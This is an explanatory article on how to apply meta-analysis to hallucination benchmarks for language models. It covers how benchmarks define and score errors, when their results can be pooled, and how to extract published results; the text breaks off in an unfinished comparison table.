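# Pooling results across hallucination benchmarks with meta-analysis

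## Hallucination benchmarks and the purpose of meta-analysis

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact. Researchers call this hallucination. They measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers, and they have proposed many techniques for reducing it. A typical paper tests one technique on a few models and benchmarks that its authors chose. Anyone who wants to know whether giving a model a search engine reduces hallucination, and by how much, will find many results from different models, questions and scoring rules.

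Medical researchers face a similar problem when many separate trials test the same drug. They use meta-analysis, a set of statistical methods that combines the results of separate studies into one estimate and measures how uncertain that estimate is and how much the studies disagree. The same methods can work on benchmark results, but hallucination benchmarks differ a good deal, so a reader needs to know what each kind measures before combining any of them.

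### The main kinds of benchmark

Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as hallucination, but most benchmarks test either factuality (agreement with facts about the world) or faithfulness (agreement with a source text that the user supplies). An answer can pass one test and fail the other. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes a model that correctly says Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the reference text does not contain it, so the model has hallucinated by a faithfulness standard.

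The simplest factuality tests consist of short questions that a model answers from memory. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. The model answers Queen Urraca of Castile, but the right answer is Dulce of Barcelona. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has several thousand such questions, and a grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model can fail on it because it never learned an obscure fact. TruthfulQA, an older set by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, so a model can fail by repeating what it has learned people commonly say. For example, one question asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The tempting answer is arthritis, but there is no good evidence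 for it.

Even short questions can have wrong reference answers, which cause correct responses to be counted as hallucinations. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision by Google researchers, reports that the original SimpleQA contained such errors, leaned towards certain topics and question forms, and drew on a narrow range of source documents. The revised set has 1,000 questions, of which 18% concern politics, 12% sports and only 5% history, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page.

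Long answers are rarely all true or all false, so they need to be scored differently. FActScore, introduced by Sewon Min and colleagues in 2023, breaks generated biographies into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes and died in Vienna in 1934" makes five claims, and only the place of death is wrong, so it scores 80%. LongFact applies the same idea to a wider range of topics, with an automated judge (a language model or classifier that decides whether something is a hallucination) that looks up claims through Google Search. Both benchmarks score individual claims, and the share of claims that are false can be very different from the share of answers that contain a false claim. If answers average 50 claims and 2% of the claims are false, scattered at random, about 64% of the answers contain at least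 one false claim.

Faithfulness tests supply a document and check whether the response stays within it. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a passage about a friend named Hill, and the model writes about Lucas instead. In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, models answer requests about long documents, and several language models judge whether the document supports each response. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has run a public leaderboard since 2023 on which every model summarises the same articles. It keeps the articles private and has since introduced a harder set. The leaderboard's main measure is the percentage of summaries with unsupported content, which depends heavily on the judge. Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), reports that both purpose-built detectors and general-purpose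 language models still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

Unlike the other benchmarks, HaluEval, which Junyi Li and colleagues published in 2023, tests whether a model can detect hallucinations in a text it is given. For instance, if the text says that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, the model should answer that it contains a hallucination, since the capital is Riyadh. The score measures detection accuracy. A model could score very well and still hallucinate freely in its own writing, so a HaluEval score is not a hallucination rate, although the benchmark regularly appears in the same lists as the others.

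### One model, several hallucination rates

A widely used benchmark in late 2026 is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, which models answer without any search tool. Its published "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. The latter include incorrect answers, partial answers and abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know. A model that got 90 questions right and 9 wrong, and abstained on one, would have a hallucination rate of 90%.

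Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, shows how much this matters. Artificial Analysis gives it the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 68%, and a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The model therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 22% divided by the 32% of questions it did not get right, or about 69%.

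Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it answered roughly 59% of the questions correctly and under 5% incorrectly. It abstained or answered only in part on the remaining third or so. It gave fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 but also far fewer false ones, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not show.

Scores also depend on the question set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the other scale, for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of the earlier version. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. Version 1.1, launched in October, dropped questions that had become too easy, which is probably the main reason for the eleven-point gap between the two models. Fable's safeguards, which hand some requests to other models, may also contribute. Using only the public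 questions is unlikely to explain the gap, since Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on public and private questions.

Mythos 5.1's results are hard to summarize in a single number because it got better in some ways and worse in others. In Anthropic's automated audit, it was less prone than earlier models to invent the contents of files, tool outputs or a user's previous messages. On the closed-book questions, it abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones.

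Other developers measure different things. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and recorded whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns against treating the resulting rates as typical of ordinary use, because these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified and 68.8% on its FACTS suite, which covers recall, questions about images and questions that need web search. The hallucination sections of the Anthropic and OpenAI cards do not include TruthfulQA, the original SimpleQA or HaluEval, but these benchmarks still matter because many published tests of anti-hallucination techniques predate the newer ones.

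### Mitigations and baselines

A mitigation is any change to the prompt, decoding, retrieval or training that is meant to reduce hallucination. Alansari and Luqman sort mitigations into prompting, retrieval, reasoning and training, and cite an earlier survey that also lists decoding. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) use "mitigation" only for repairs to a model's output and call earlier changes to data or training "prevention". The distinction matters little for pooling, since researchers can test both kinds of change with a before-and-after comparison.

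- Retrieval supplies the model with documents from a search engine or database to answer from.
- Prompting changes only the instructions, for example by telling the model to reason step by step or to check a draft before answering.
- Decoding changes alter how the software picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes.
- Further training adjusts the model itself, with examples of accurate answers or with rewards for giving them.
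- Abstention methods lead the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, and may use a prompt, training or a confidence threshold to do so.

A model that declines every question never hallucinates, so a hallucination rate can obscure the downside of abstention. Zhang and colleagues treat "Sorry, I don't know" as a separate fault, under-informativeness, when the user asked for something the model should have supplied.

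Each data point in a meta-analysis of mitigations is a pair of scores for the same model on the same benchmark, one with the mitigation and one without it (the baseline). The two runs should otherwise be identical, including the questions and the grader. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* that when models answer different subsets of questions, a gap in their scores reflects both the quality of the models and the difficulty of the questions. Their benchmark avoids this by giving 79 models the same 80 items.

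Many before-and-after figures don't meet this requirement. Google DeepMind reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro, but nobody outside Google can tell which of the many changes between the two models caused the increase. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. Between the same two models, the error rate fell by 55% on the search part of the FACTS suite and by 35% on the part that tests recall.

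An effect size expresses the difference between a mitigation and the baseline as a number on a common scale. For outcomes with two values, such as hallucinated or not, it is usually the log odds ratio, which compares the odds of hallucinating with and without the mitigation and is negative when the mitigation helps. The standard error is the uncertainty in an effect size that comes from the limited number of test items, since a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different score. If a model's true hallucination rate is 30%, the rate measured on 100 questions will typically be off by four or five percentage points, and the rate measured on 10,000 questions by about half a point.

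### Why averages and counts of wins mislead

Suppose three papers test the same mitigation and report these hallucination rates (the numbers are invented):

| Test | Items | Baseline | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 1,000 | 60% | 57% |
| Document summaries | 1,000 | 4% | 2% |
| Expert medical questions | 100 | 30% | 35% |

The mitigation halved the hallucinations in summaries, yet it seems to do nothing in the plain average, which is 31.3% both with and without it. The average counts percentage points, so the fall from 4% to 2% in summaries has less effect than the fall from 60% to 57% on another benchmark, a reduction of only one twentieth. A plain average also gives a test with 100 questions as much weight as one with 1,000. The medical test therefore cancels both improvements with five additional wrong answers, even though the standard error of that change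 is more than six points and the extra errors could easily be luck.

Averages of raw scores also depend on which benchmarks each paper chooses. A team that tests on hard questions can report a worse average than a team that tests on easy ones, even if its mitigations work better.

Counting wins gives two to one in favour of the mitigation, which is the right direction, but a count doesn't measure the size of each effect. Suppose the baseline rate is 30%, a mitigation lowers it to 24%, and researchers test it on 200 questions, with separate questions for each run. The mitigation will come out ahead about nine times in ten. A mitigation with one-fifth of the effect, lowering the rate to 28.8%, will also come out ahead about nine times in ten if the tests have 5,000 questions.

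Counting only the statistically significant wins is worse, though it looks more careful. Only about 27% of the 200-question tests would reach the usual threshold for significance. A reader of ten such papers would probably see two or three successes and seven or eight failures, and might well conclude that the mitigation does not work. Pooling the same ten tests would give an effect about four times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the mitigation works.

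### What a meta-analysis does, and what medicine uses it for

A meta-analyst converts every result to the same effect size, calculates its standard error, and takes a weighted average in which more precise results count for more. The version most relevant to benchmarks is the random-effects model, which allows a mitigation's true effect to vary. The mitigation may work better on some models or some kinds of question, so the analyst estimates both the mean and the spread of the true effects. The spread is often more useful than the mean, because the analyst can use it to distinguish a mitigation that helps a little everywhere from one that has a good average effect but makes matters worse in a quarter of settings.

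In medicine, the main purpose of meta-analysis is to find out whether a treatment works when single trials are too small to show it. In a well-known example from 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled 33 trials, spanning three decades, of the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase as a treatment for heart attacks. They added the trials one at a time in order of date. The eight trials completed by 1973, with 2,432 patients, were already enough to show clearly that the drug reduced deaths. Later trials enrolled more than 34,000 further patients, and their results narrowed the uncertainty without changing the estimate much. Doctors also use meta-analyses to write treatment guidelines, look for side effects too rare to show up in one trial, and learn which patients benefit most.

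Surveys of hallucination research have begun to use systematic search, the first half of this procedure. Lamba and colleagues narrowed 157 candidate articles to 30 and recorded the exclusions in a flow diagram like those in medical reviews. However, they chose papers to represent each kind of technique and favoured influential ones over complete coverage. This is a reasonable way to introduce newcomers to a field, but it would be a poor way to estimate how well a mitigation works, because a paper may have become influential because its effect was large.

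## Deciding which benchmarks can be pooled

The streptokinase trials all counted deaths, an outcome doctors rarely disagree about, but papers on hallucination use that word for several different outcomes. Before pooling them, an analyst has to write down the question that the pooled number will answer and keep only the benchmarks that bear on it. "Does retrieval reduce hallucination?" is too vague to exclude any benchmark. Several benchmarks can help answer "Does retrieval reduce the share of short factual questions that a model answers wrongly?", but a summarisation benchmark cannot.

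### What benchmarks count as an error

Benchmarks differ in what counts as an error, whether an abstention counts as one, what unit graders score, what source of truth they use, and who the graders are.

The definition of an error can vary even within a single set of questions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules for grading an answer against a short reference answer. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if any claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim, such as a name or a date, is false.

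Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". Both rules accept "Mary Shelley" and reject "Percy Shelley" and "Mary Shelley, in 1850" (the book came out in 1818). Another answer might be "Mary Shelley, who published it anonymously in 1818". This answer is true, so the other rule accepts it, but it is a hallucination under the faithfulness rule because the reference mentions neither the date nor the anonymity.

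Papers meant to measure factual correctness often apply the faithfulness rule by accident. Several that Valjakka and colleagues examined label answers with ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. One accepts an answer that scores above 0.3, while another requires at least 0.5. The long answer about *Frankenstein* scores 0.4 against its two-word reference, so it would be correct in the first paper and a hallucination in the second.

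To check the automated labels, the researchers had a person label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness. The automated labels agreed with this person's labels much less than a second person's did. For most combinations of judge and model, agreement improved when the researchers rewrote the judge's prompt to ask about factual correctness instead of faithfulness.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score "I don't know". SimpleQA has a separate category for it. On the written-answer version of TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" counts as truthful. TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, is usually scored on plain accuracy, so an abstention counts as wrong. The graders for *HalluScore* (2026), another question-answering benchmark, counted abstentions and hesitant wrong answers as errors but not as hallucinations. These choices can decide the result if a mitigation changes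 the abstention rate, but hardly matter otherwise.

Scores also depend on the unit graders count. The sentence about Marie Curie that scored 80% by claims would score zero if graders counted whole sentences. Newer benchmarks have tended to use finer units, according to *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*. Mixing units also makes answer length a problem. When 2% of claims are false, a prompt that cuts answers from 50 claims to 25 lowers the share of answers with a false claim from about 64% to about 40%, although the share of false claims is still 2%.

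FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, while LongFact's judge searches the web, so a true claim that is missing from Wikipedia can fail on FActScore and pass on LongFact. The source used to check claims can also favour some mitigations over others. For example, a model that retrieves Wikipedia articles has an advantage when the grader also uses Wikipedia.

| Benchmark | Unit | Source of truth | "I don't know" |
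|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Answer | Reference answer | Separate category |
| TriviaQA | Answer | List of accepted answers | Usually wrong |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | Answer | Lists of true and false answers | Truthful |
| FActScore | Claim | Wikipedia | Left out of the score |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summary | The supplied article | Left out of the rate |

The label "hallucination benchmark" is of little help in deciding which benchmarks can be pooled. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), a study of how much results depend on prompt wording, includes CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, among its factuality hallucination benchmarks.

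### Narrow and broad pools

A narrow pool includes only similar benchmarks, such as those that ask short factual questions, define errors the same way and score abstentions by the same rule. Its mean is easy to interpret, and someone who runs a similar system can use it. But only four or five results may qualify, which is too few to estimate well how much the true effect varies. They also can't show whether the mitigation works on other kinds of benchmarks.

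A broad pool, such as one covering trivia, biographies and summaries, can show whether a mitigation helps across the range of things people do with models, and which benchmark features go with larger effects. A narrow pool can't show the latter, because its results all share the same features. But the mean of a broad pool may not match the effect on any one task. If retrieval lowers the log odds of hallucinating by 0.8 on trivia and has no effect on summaries, a pool with equal amounts of each will give a mean reduction of 0.4, which is wrong for both.

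Statisticians have argued about which studies can be pooled for almost as long as meta-analysis has existed. In 1977 Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass pooled 375 studies of very different kinds of psychotherapy, and critics complained that they had mixed apples and oranges. Glass replied that mixing them is sensible if you want to know about fruit. In other words, a broad pool is fine when the question is broad, but the analyst still has to check that everything in the pool is relevant to that question.

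Averaging safety tests that measure different things can make a leaderboard a poor predictor of how models rank on new prompts. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) examined a leaderboard that averages nine safety tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measure whether its output contains harmful language. The paper compared the leaderboard's ranking of models with a ranking on newly written harmful prompts, using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average of the seven refusal tests had a correlation of 0.670 with the new ranking. Adding the other two tests, which had weakly negative correlations with the new ranking, lowered this to −0.016.

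An analyst can use both narrow and broad pools. It is safer to define the narrow pools first and then treat them as groups within a broad one, so that readers can see whether the groups' results differ in ways the overall mean doesn't show.

### What hallucination papers have measured

Pooling benchmarks without checking their definitions of hallucination could combine results for different kinds of error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, even if the model expressed it hesitantly, while 21% defined hallucination as a departure from a supplied source and 4% as an inconsistency within one response. Only 23% of the papers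 treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty.

The researchers also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors before telling them the study's hypotheses. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Nineteen thought it was important to know whether a model lacks a fact or has it and misapplies it. Authors who answer a survey about definitions may care more about definitions than their colleagues do, so these proportions probably don't hold for the whole field. That bias is less likely to explain the gap between what the authors recommend and what they did, and the audit, which didn't rely on volunteers, found much the same thing.

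Kim and colleagues propose a re-elicitation test that sorts errors by what happens when the model gets another chance. They take a question that the model answered wrongly and ask it again in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, under several instructions and five decoding settings. The error then falls into one of three classes:

- It is a *semantic illusion* if any attempt produces the right answer. The name comes from a trick question in psychology, in which people who know perfectly well that Noah built the ark will say that Moses took two animals of each kind.
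- It is *expressed uncertainty* if every attempt fails but the model admits doubt in at least one. Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination.
- It is a *confabulation* if every attempt fails and the model never admits doubt.

The labels depend on the model as well as the question. They stabilize after about ten paraphrases, when they agree well with the labels from all 30 (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is about 0.8). Further paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

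Kim and colleagues used this test to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or mitigating hallucination. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA and used two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They labelled the errors twice, once with instructions that only asked for an answer and once with instructions that also invited the model to say "I don't know". The detection and correction rates below are averages over the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates.

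| | Semantic illusions | Confabulations | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Errors missed, no invitation | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with invitation | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, no invitation | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Flagged errors corrected, with invitation | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

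Without the invitation, the methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged and only 3.9% of the confabulations. They were best at detecting expressed uncertainty, where the answer already contained a warning. A paper that counts abstentions as hallucinations could therefore report good detection for a method that mostly detects phrases like "I don't know".

The type of method also mattered. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%, and even they did better on semantic illusions. Among methods that use uncertainty, those that estimate it from the model's internal activations were best at detecting confabulations, and those that estimate it from the model's words were worst.

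For pooling, the most striking figures may be the shares of errors. One added instruction moved nearly a third of all errors from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, though it taught the model nothing. A paper that counts only confident errors could present this as a large success, and a paper that counts every failure to answer could find no benefit at all. (A single admission of doubt in any attempt is enough for the label, so the change in ordinary use would be smaller.)

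Part of the gap in correction rates between semantic illusions and confabulations follows from the definitions. Gemma answered a typical semantic illusion correctly on 17% of its paraphrases, and Llama on 13%. Rephrasing the question would therefore correct some of these errors and, by definition, none of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues answer that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that do no paraphrasing. So the result isn't purely circular, but I would expect almost any method that varies a model's answers to look better on semantic illusions, even if it does nothing more than that.

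An analyst also can't pool the correction rates as they stand. They count the wrong answers that a method corrected but not the right answers that it made wrong, so they don't measure the net change from the baseline. The study covers two small models and short questions with no source text, so it has little bearing on summaries or on the best models of late 2026. Still, it gives good reason to expect the same mitigation to have different effects on benchmarks with different mixtures of errors. Kim and colleagues recommend that papers report the three classes separately, which would let an analyst pool each one on its own.

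### Do the measures agree about models?

Social scientists check a new measure by testing whether it agrees with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and agrees less with measures of different concepts (discriminant validity). Four studies provide evidence on whether hallucination measures would pass these tests.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six types of automatic measure on the same responses, using four datasets, 37 language models and five decoding methods. Correlations between the measures were mostly weak. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 for agreement with human labels on three dialogue sets, but only 0.49 and 0.53 on two parts of HaluEval, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-4 did best on average, at 0.74, and was more consistent.

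Some of the agreement reported in the paper was misleading. Two measures correctly labelled largely the same responses on two of the dialogue sets, but only because both labelled every response a hallucination and most of them were. Abstention was a problem here too, because Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores on a measure of similarity to the reference text but raised their scores from Critic and GPT-4.

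Detectors that use a model's internal activations show a similar split. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) created several kinds of artificial errors and tested three activation-based signals on Llama 3.1 8B. One signal perfectly separated incoherent answers from the rest, while another ranked incoherent answers as less suspicious than correct ones almost every time.

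Deniz and colleagues compared how models rank on their hallucination test and on older, fixed benchmarks. In their test, a language model writes new questions from Wikipedia passages, and automatic checks remove those whose answers the passage does not support. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.695 with SimpleQA, 0.653 with TriviaQA and 0.289 with TruthfulQA. Ignoring ties, this means the new test orders about 85% of pairs of models the same way as SimpleQA and about 64% the same way as TruthfulQA. Chance agreement would be 50%.

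SimpleQA's correlation with the new test could hardly have been much higher, since the versions the researchers generated from scratch had an average correlation with one another of only about 0.74. TruthfulQA's weak correlation is less certain because the comparison involved only about 20 models and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). But we would expect a weak correlation if resisting popular misconceptions and recalling facts are partly separate abilities. The combined score for all three old benchmarks had a correlation of 0.567 with the new test, lower than SimpleQA or TriviaQA alone.

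Even a high correlation between two benchmarks may have little to do with hallucination. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks, a group that included TruthfulQA, often agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as well as they agreed with each other. Two hallucination benchmarks could rank models alike only because better models tend to be better at most things. The study could not check this because it had no hallucination category.

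The way a benchmark is scored also affects the rankings. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a language model scored the test, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. I would not rely on this second result, because nearly all the model-scored tests in that comparison were refusal tests, which makes the effects of format and concept very hard to separate. The first result is a good enough reason to treat the multiple-choice and written-answer versions of TruthfulQA as different benchmarks.

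### Do they agree about mitigations?

All of these correlations concern which models do better, but pooling requires that a mitigation have a similar effect on each benchmark in the pool, or at least that its effects bear on the same question.

Two benchmarks can rank models identically even when a mitigation works on only one of them. Suppose three models hallucinate on 20%, 40% and 60% of trivia questions and in 2%, 4% and 6% of summaries. If a search tool halves all the trivia rates and leaves the summary rates unchanged, both benchmarks still rank the models in the same order. Two benchmarks can also rank models in opposite orders while a mitigation halves every rate on both.

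To test agreement about effects, researchers would have to run many mitigations on the same models and on both benchmarks, and check whether the mitigations with large effects on one also have large effects on the other. None of the four studies did this. Kim and colleagues came close by running the same 14 methods on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, but they combined the two sets in their main results.

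The closest to direct evidence is a study by Kulkarni and colleagues of two changes that can serve as mitigations: instruction tuning (further training on examples of following instructions) and the choice of decoding method. They tested whether each change affected nine scores on TruthfulQA and on a dialogue dataset. Instruction tuning had a statistically significant effect in 16 of the 18 tests, and decoding method did in 17. So these changes had detectable effects on most of the measures, even though the measures correlate weakly with each other. This is mildly encouraging, but a significance test doesn't show whether the effects were of similar size, and with 37 models even small effects have a good chance of reaching significance.

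A low correlation between two benchmarks' rankings is a useful sign that they may measure different things, but a high correlation is not enough to justify pooling them.

### An eligibility rule

With so little direct evidence about effects, the decision has to rest mainly on what the benchmarks measure. The analyst should make it before looking at any results, because a rule written afterwards can exclude whatever is inconvenient. The starting point is one sentence that names the mitigation, the task and the error. A benchmark belongs in the narrow pool if it meets these conditions:

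1. The model under test writes the text that graders score. This rules out multiple-choice tests. It also rules out HaluEval and other sets on which a model only judges existing text, which the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) calls discriminative benchmarks.
2. The task and the definition of an error match the sentence.
3. Abstentions follow the same rule as in the rest of the pool, or the paper reports enough for the analyst to apply that rule.
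4. Graders score the same unit, or the paper publishes enough detail to convert it.
5. The benchmark allows a real baseline, in which the model works without the mitigation.

The first and last conditions also apply to broad pools. The others can be looser there, as long as a lower error rate still answers the broad question and the analyst records each difference as a possible moderator. Benchmarks with different sources of truth or different judges can go in either kind of pool, but the analyst should record those differences too. If nobody has compared a judge with human labels, the analyst should repeat the calculation without the results that judge scored.

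SimpleQA and TriviaQA can both be used to test whether retrieval reduces wrong answers to short factual questions, and graders score whole answers on both. But a plain TriviaQA accuracy score does not separate "I don't know" from a wrong answer. A paper can go into the narrow pool if it includes the model's responses or a count of abstentions. A paper that reports only accuracy should stay out, since retrieval may well change how often a model declines to answer.

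SimpleQA tests recall, while TruthfulQA tests resistance to popular mistakes, which a search engine may well repeat. If the meta-analysis is about recalling facts, TruthfulQA fails the second condition. If it is about false answers to short questions in general, the written-answer version of TruthfulQA can join a broad pool, with question type as a moderator. The analyst can make the two benchmarks' abstention rules match by counting only false answers as errors.

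A paper could report a hallucination rate from either FActScore or Vectara's leaderboard, but FActScore's would be the share of claims that Wikipedia does not support, and Vectara's would be the share of summaries that go beyond the source article. The two therefore don't belong in the same narrow pool. For studies of retrieval, they don't belong in the same broad pool either, because every model on Vectara's leaderboard is given the article, so there is no baseline without a source. A decoding method could be tested on both, and an analyst who wanted to know whether it reduces unsupported statements in longer texts could pool the results, provided that Vectara's summaries were rescored claim by claim.

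## Collecting published results and checking the comparisons

The eligibility rule is one part of a protocol, the plan that a meta-analyst writes before collecting any results. Medical reviewers usually divide their question into the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome, and a study that looks relevant can fail on any of the four. In *MetaSyn*, a collection of 422 published meta-analyses for testing AI systems, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that a reviewer may need to include one article and exclude another on the same topic because the second has the wrong comparison group or follow-up period.

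For benchmark results, the four parts are the models and type of question, the mitigation, the baseline, and the definition of an error. The protocol should also cover where the analyst will search, which results to take from a paper that reports many, what would make a comparison unfair, and which analyses to run. If the analyst publishes the protocol with a date, readers can check whether the rules changed after the analyst collected the results.

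Reviews of AI research can meet this standard. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) preregistered a review of recommendations on AI evaluation as part of their work on *EVALUATION CARDS*, a system for presenting AI test results. They narrowed 748 candidate papers to 52, and two people then independently extracted and classified 730 recommendations. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.865 on every category that allowed only one label.

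### Finding and recording results

Machine-learning researchers often post a preprint months before a conference accepts the paper, and some preprints never appear anywhere else. A search that excludes preprints will miss many results on recent models. Including preprints adds papers that no referee has checked, but this may not matter much. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) included results from preprints in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, and their main finding about step-by-step prompting stayed the same after they dropped every paper that had not passed peer review.

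The unit of extraction is a comparison, not a paper. A paper that tests two mitigations on three models and four benchmarks contains 24 comparisons, and each needs its own record. An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mitigation | Five retrieved Wikipedia passages per question |
| Model | Exact name and version |
| Benchmark | SimpleQA Verified, all questions |
| Baseline | Same model and prompt, no passages |
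| Items | 1,000 in each run |
| Scoring rule | Answers graded incorrect; abstentions counted separately |
| Result | 310 incorrect without passages, 240 with them |
| Settings | Temperature 0, one answer per question |
| Origin | The authors ran both arms themselves |

The analyst can't calculate a standard error without the item count, which is easy to forget. Benchmark names can also be imprecise. In an example from Reuel and colleagues, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is actually the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported for one part of MATH-500, a smaller set than MATH.

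Papers and leaderboards often leave out the settings used to run a test. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, was missing from 93.9%. The analyst can ask the researchers for a missing setting or look in their code. If the setting still can't be found, the analyst should record it as unknown instead of assuming a default.

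Two people should extract each result independently, then settle any differences by checking the paper. The most damaging mistakes are simple ones, such as reading an accuracy column as an error rate or confusing the mitigation's row with the baseline's. Either mistake reverses the sign of the effect.

Copied results are harder to spot. Authors often take baseline scores from an earlier paper's table rather than rerunning the model. If five papers copy one baseline, the analyst has five comparisons but only one baseline run, and an unlucky run will make all five mitigations look better than they are. The copied score may also come from a different prompt or grader. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%, which is larger than the effect of many mitigations.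 If a score matches an earlier paper's to the last decimal, that is a good reason to check where it came from.

### What automated extraction can do

Extracting results by hand is slow, but language models can do much of it. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to build LLMEvalDB, a database of 18,127 results from 1,737 papers. Their software scanned more than 300,000 arXiv papers from 2023 and 2024, found tables with results for four proprietary models, and copied the benchmark, model, prompting method, number of worked examples in the prompt, metric and score. This took a day and cost less than $500. Experts needed nearly eight minutes per table, which comes to about 350 hours for all 2,694 tables, not counting the search.

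Two doctoral students checked 40 records against the papers. The model and metric were always right, the score was right 98.8% of the time, and the benchmark name and number of examples were each right 95% of the time. The prompting method was right only 86.3% of the time. Errors in this field matter most in a meta-analysis of prompting, because the analyst uses it to identify which score belongs to the mitigation and which to the baseline. If errors in different fields are independent, only about 77% of the records have all six fields right.

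LLMEvalDB also has gaps that better extraction wouldn't fill. About 30% of the records are missing the prompting method and half are missing the number of examples, mostly because the papers didn't report them. The database has no field for the number of test items, so an analyst would have to look up the size of each benchmark or subset to calculate standard errors. LLMEvalDB is very useful for finding comparisons to check, but its records aren't ready to pool yet.

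Current systems are worse at deciding which studies to include. Xie and colleagues tested several on 86 of their meta-analyses. The best search tool's top 200 candidates contained 91.7% of the articles that the original reviewers had included, but no system listed more than 51.2% of those articles in its final report. GPT-5.4 listed only 48% even when it received only the articles the reviewers had included. A model may leave an article off its list without having judged it ineligible, but a system that explicitly screened each article also accepted only 49% of the correct ones it had found. Newer models may do better.

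The choice of which studies to include can change a meta-analysis's result. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, which uses language models to find and select studies and extract their data, and ordinary code to calculate the statistics. They used it to examine whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than those written by people, a question that Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel had studied by hand in 2025. Both analyses used Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in standard deviations.

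| | Manual | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
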